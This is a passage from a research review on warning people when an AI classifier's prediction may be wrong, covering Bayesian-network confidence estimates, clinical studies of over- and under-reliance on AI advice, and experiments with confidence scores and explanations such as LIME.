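If half of all statements are true, a statement in which the model has a confidence of 90% or more has only a 67% chance of being true, or 0.65/(0.65 + 0.32). The model's confidence in related claims can correct a misjudgement. Suppose its confidence in a true statement is 10%, which gives the statement a 29% chance of being true. If its confidence in an equivalent statement is 95%, the chance rises to 45%, and if its confidence in the exact opposite is also 10%, the chance rises further, to 67%.

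On two sets of factual statements, this method improved error detection by 3% to 9% over earlier methods, measured by AUROC and a related score. The calculation assumes that, once the truth of the claims is known, the model's confidence in each claim is independent evidence. But all the judgements come from one model. If that model has learned a misconception, its confidence in every related claim may be wrong in a consistent way, and the network would then assign a higher probability to the mistake.

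More recent Bayesian networks of this kind have other purposes. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) uses language models to fill in the probability tables of existing networks. In *ANCHOR*, Qiu, Luo and colleagues (2026) have models such as Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 list the factors relevant to a decision and estimate their probabilities. They then combine these in a naive Bayes model and a second network that allows for dependence between factors. They measured the decisions' accuracy and agreement with human judgements, but did not test whether low probabilities identified the wrong decisions.

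## Whether people use the warnings well

A score, rule or flag has no effect until someone decides whether to keep the prediction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure that decision, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A flag that makes a clinician reject more predictions will usually reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance, so a study has to measure both. A common measure, the share of cases in which people agree with the program, can't distinguish between the two errors.

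### The cost of acting on a flag

In the diabetes training set, 22 of the 55 predictions flagged by LINDA-BN's rules (40%) were wrong. With two classes, rejecting a prediction means choosing the other class. A clinician who rejected all 55 would correct 22 errors and make 33 new ones, which would lower accuracy from 75.9% to 73.0%. If all errors are equally harmful, switching helps only when more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong.

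Errors rarely cost the same, though. Of the flagged predictions, 35 were "diabetes" (14 of them wrong) and 20 were "healthy" (8 wrong). The table counts a false "diabetes" as a cost of 1:

| What the clinic does with the 55 flagged predictions | Total cost if a missed case costs 1 | Total cost if a missed case costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 22 | 38 |
| Switches them all | 33 | 75 |
| Switches only the "healthy" ones | 26 | 26 |
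| Orders a conclusive test for each, at a cost of 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Let q be the chance that a "healthy" output is wrong, M the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false "diabetes". Switching the output to "diabetes" pays when

q × M > (1 − q) × F

For flagged "healthy" outputs q is 40%, so the clinic should switch them to "diabetes" if a missed case is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false "diabetes". Of the 138 unflagged "healthy" outputs, 23 were also wrong, or one in six, so the clinic should switch those too if a missed case is more than five times as bad. The flag therefore affects the decision only between those two ratios. As long as missing a case is the worse error, the flag should never lead anyone to switch a "diabetes" output.

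The flag affects whether to order a second test over a similar range of costs. If both kinds of error cost the same, a conclusive test is worth ordering when its price is below the error rate times the cost of an error. That limit is 40% of an error's cost for flagged predictions and 21% for the rest. The clinic should therefore test everyone if the price is below 21% of an error's cost, only flagged patients if it is between 21% and 40%, and nobody if it is above 40%. When tests are scarce, the flag also helps the clinic use them on the patients whose predictions are more often wrong.

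The clinician's own judgement is often the only second check. Replacing the classifier's answers with hers on the flagged cases helps only if she is right about more than 60% of them, and these cases may well be hard for her too.

### Clinicians with correct and incorrect advice

Both kinds of mistake appear in recent medical studies. In the 2025 experiment *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made a judgement, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). The advice therefore corrected 139 errors and caused 82, whereas following the AI in all of these cases would have corrected 1,384 and caused 569. Warnings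 could have prevented at most the 82 errors, while the dermatologists' reluctance to accept correct advice left 1,245 uncorrected.

Under-reliance also appears in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), where examiners looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. The results of *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) suggest over-reliance instead. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the program suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. The study attributes this gap to automation bias, a tendency to defer to machines, but part of the gap may exist because the children whom the program misdiagnosed were also harder for people to diagnose.

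A 2026 scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, but in studies that measured agreement, people agreed with it less often than with correct advice. Experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice. Clinicians can therefore detect some errors without a warning, so a warning is useful only for errors they would otherwise miss.

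*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports the most direct test of a warning, a randomised trial in which pharmacists checked whether mock prescriptions had been filled correctly. Some worked alone, some with a program that gave only its verdict, and some with one that also showed its uncertainty. Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty were more likely than either other group to reject a correctly filled medication that the program had recommended accepting. Those who saw only the verdict sometimes relied on it too much. Showing uncertainty may still have been the better choice, because rejecting a correct medication usually leads to a second check, while dispensing a wrong one can injure a patient.

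### Confidence scores

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested the simplest signal, the maximum class probability. They recruited 72 people online to predict from eight census attributes whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 cases, saw information from the model and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Participants earned five cents for each right answer and lost two for each wrong one. The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels between 50% and 100%, so low-confidence predictions were much more common than in ordinary use.

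Participants who saw no confidence score used the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. Those who saw a score used the answer clearly more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. A reliability signal is supposed to have this effect, and the statistical evidence for it was strong (p < 0.001). But the final answers did not become more accurate.

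The reason is the same as in the 60% calculation. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate than they were at every confidence level. A participant who went only by the score would therefore have done best to follow the model every time, even when its confidence was near 50%. Zhang and colleagues had hoped to give some participants an advantage by hiding marital status, the most important attribute, from the model. Hiding it made little difference, partly because the model's accuracy on other test data fell only from 84% to 83%.

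They then showed nine more people a SHAP chart of each attribute's contribution instead of a score. These participants used the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level, much like those who saw nothing extra, and they were no more accurate. This is some evidence against the argument that such charts alert readers to a doubtful prediction by showing that it has no strong reasons behind it. But with nine people in each group of this comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

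Other work supports the distinction between lowering trust in all answers and lowering it mainly in wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which hedged wording made people less confident and less likely to accept answers, but no more accurate. A cautious tone throughout lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AI could help people make better decisions when its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, which is roughly what AUROC measures.

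People may also follow signals that nobody designed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people answered questions with help from several AI systems. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. But when one AI system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the share of missed opportunities rose to 64.5%. People seem to treat a model's agreement with them as a reliability signal, and this signal fails when both make the same mistake. Adding a second language model as a checker could make this worse, since language models often share mistakes.

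People also weigh a warning against the opinion they already hold. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026) describes similar scepticism among people who had judged a pair of faces before seeing the advice. Those who changed a wrong answer to the right one were no more confident afterwards than those who ended up wrong. Such scepticism could limit over-reliance on a classifier, but it also makes correct advice less likely to change people's minds.

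### Explanations of advice and of confidence

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining an AI's uncertainty or its verdict didn't significantly change people's confidence in their decisions or their own ratings of how much they relied on the AI. About 200 people made decisions with AI advice. One group saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, another an explanation of its verdict, and a third no explanation. Their average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively. Low AI certainty did lower people's confidence, whether or not it was explained.

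Other explanations raised confidence without improving judgement. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants' confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's prediction (3.66 before, 3.61 after). It rose to 3.81 when they saw an explanation, but their accuracy was no higher than with the prediction alone. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations from a language model made readers more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

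If-then rules can have the same effect. In *Evaluating XAI*, Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked 45 Dutch adults without diabetes to imagine that they had type 1 diabetes and to choose whether to take more or less insulin than usual. A program's advice was right two thirds of the time. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw rules, such as a temperature above which the advice would change. A third saw the advice with two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had been right and one in which different advice had been right. Everyone had 18 practice rounds with feedback, so they could learn when the program tended to be wrong.

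Over the next 30 decisions, both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, including when it was wrong. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) and marginal for rules (p = 0.049). The analysis excluded one person in the rule group who had followed the advice only a third of the time. Neither group made significantly more correct decisions than the group without explanations. People's ratings of how well they could predict the program's mistakes barely correlated with how many correct decisions they made (r = 0.15).

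These rules described the program's logic, not its error rates, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to reliability rules.

An earlier proposal comes closer to a statement about errors. Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, compute confidence from similar past cases whose true outcomes are known. In the simplest version, a program finds the k most similar cases, counts those in which the present advice would have been right (a) or wrong (b), and reports

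(a − b) / k

If seven of the ten most similar patients had diabetes, a prediction of diabetes scores 0.4. The program can show the clinician those ten patients as its explanation, and she can judge whether they resemble her own patient.

The researchers described this measure and two others to operators of ships that hold their position automatically. The operators understood the case-based measure best but at first preferred a neural network's softmax probability, because they expected anything accurate in their work to be complicated. In a survey about a self-driving car, 40 people preferred a summary of the car's past experience to a specific example of its advice being wrong. That preference could be a problem, because users may need to see past failures. Neither study measured whether anyone made better decisions.

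*Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) explains a confidence score by finding a small change to the input that would raise or lower the score without changing the predicted class. In one example, a model predicts with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earns less than $50,000. Confidence here is the gap between the two class probabilities, so the model gives its prediction a probability of 78.9%. If the worker were a manager, the prediction would stay the same but its confidence would fall to 30.1%.

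Le and colleagues tested this with 180 people, half working with predictions of income and half with predictions of whether employees would leave their jobs. In each half, 30 people saw a table of such changes, 30 saw a chart, and 30 saw no explanation. Each of the ten questions showed three people and asked which of them the model would be most confident about. Both kinds of explanation improved the answers and raised trust in the model, with fairly large effects (r > 0.41), but some participants misread the explanations. In the employee task, the researchers classified 41 wrong answers about categorical features from the table group, and 39 of these came from assuming a steady trend where there was none.

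The comparison favours the explanations, since the group without them had little basis for an answer. More importantly, the questions were about the model's confidence, not anyone's real income or job. Participants trusted the model more without any evidence that it deserved more trust, and the researchers leave the effect on decisions to future work. The scoring does resemble a high-stakes choice, because a right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "not enough information" scored zero. Guessing therefore raised the expected score only for someone with more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

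### LIME's simulated users

The paper that introduced LIME has a title that promises an answer to this whole question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, asked whether explanations help people decide which predictions to trust, and tested it first with simulated users. They trained classifiers to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, then ran the following procedure:

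1. Pick a quarter of the features at random and declare them suspect.
2. Remove the suspect features from a review. If the classifier's prediction changes, label the original prediction "untrustworthy".
3. Give the simulated user LIME's linear model, limited to ten features.
4. Remove the suspect features from the explanation. If the linear model's prediction changes, the simulated user distrusts the prediction.

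Simulated users given LIME's explanations matched the "trustworthy" labels better than those given explanations from three other methods, for every classifier and both sets of reviews. But a prediction counted as untrustworthy if it depended on suspect features, whether or not it was correct. A classifier might wrongly call a sarcastic review positive because of the word "brilliant", and the prediction could still count as trustworthy if that word wasn't among the suspect ones.

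The label and the user's verdict also both come from removing words and checking how a model responds, with the classifier used for the label and the surrogate for the verdict. The test therefore measures whether the surrogate responds to the removal of words as the classifier does, which is a kind of fidelity. This is useful if someone already knows which features are suspect, such as a patient's record number, but it doesn't show that LIME can identify errors.

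Ribeiro and colleagues also tested real people and found better evidence of a benefit. Online workers compared two classifiers that separated texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One scored 94.0% on its original test set but 57.3% on new web pages, because it had learned from email headers and authors' names. The other scored 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the new pages. After seeing explanations for a few texts, most workers chose the classifier that did better on the new pages.

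In another test, 27 graduate students looked at a classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Ten trusted it before seeing explanations and three afterwards. The test included no sound classifier for comparison, so it is unclear whether explanations would have reduced trust in that one too. In both tests, people judged whether to trust a classifier as a whole, which may be easier than judging one prediction. The paper also includes a wrong prediction whose explanation is reassuring. An image network labels an acoustic guitar "electric guitar" because of its fretboard, and the researchers say that seeing this increases trust in the network.

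### Explanations of Bayesian networks

The largest study of how people respond to explanations of Bayesian networks is *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (2025). Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín taught 124 members of the public the basics and gave them a five-question quiz. They analysed the answers of 88 people, excluding 25 who got fewer than four questions right and 11 others who answered too quickly or carelessly.

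Each participant saw one scenario from a network about car insurance. In one scenario, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. The network raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants rated the prediction, then saw an explanation and rated the explanation.

The explanations came from a method that Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) describe in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*. It finds the paths in the network that lead from the known facts to the variable in question, estimates how strongly each path changes the variable's probability, and describes the strongest ones in words. Here, high medical costs suggest a severe accident, which makes severe damage to the car more likely.

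Most participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it. The researchers asked about trust only after the explanation, so the increase is self-reported rather than measured by comparing trust before and after. Some participants also noticed that words such as "weakly" did not match the much larger changes in the diagram, which showed the combined effect of all the evidence.

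The scenarios had no true outcome, so none of the predictions was right or wrong. This means the study can't show whether people would have trusted a wrong prediction less after reading its explanation. The insulin experiment suggests they might have trusted it more. Babakov and colleagues acknowledge that people might respond differently if they had to act on the predictions and were responsible for the result.

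No one appears to have tested LINDA-BN's four rules with decision-makers. Babakov and colleagues knew of only two earlier published studies that tested explanations of Bayesian networks on people. In one, Kyrimi and colleagues consulted 16 medical experts. In the other, Sevilla and colleagues had 25 people with backgrounds in computing or engineering compare the two methods. Both methods explain the reasoning of a network that makes the prediction itself, not one that imitates a black box.

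The rules might do harm by wrongly reassuring people as well as by raising false alarms. In the diabetes training set, rule 1 labeled 68 of the 90 wrong predictions high-confidence, and participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment followed the model more when its confidence was high. Suppose a clinician would reject 30% of wrong predictions without the rules, but 60% of those flagged and 20% of those labeled high-confidence. With the rules, she would reject about seven more of the 22 flagged errors and about seven fewer of the other 68, so she would catch about as many errors as without them. She might also reject more of the 33 correct predictions that were flagged and fewer of the 251 that were not.

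A trial could measure all of these rates by showing three groups of clinicians the same patient cases with the prediction alone, the prediction and its maximum class probability, or the prediction and the rules' output. It would need to include wrong predictions at a realistic rate and count how often each group rejected right and wrong predictions.
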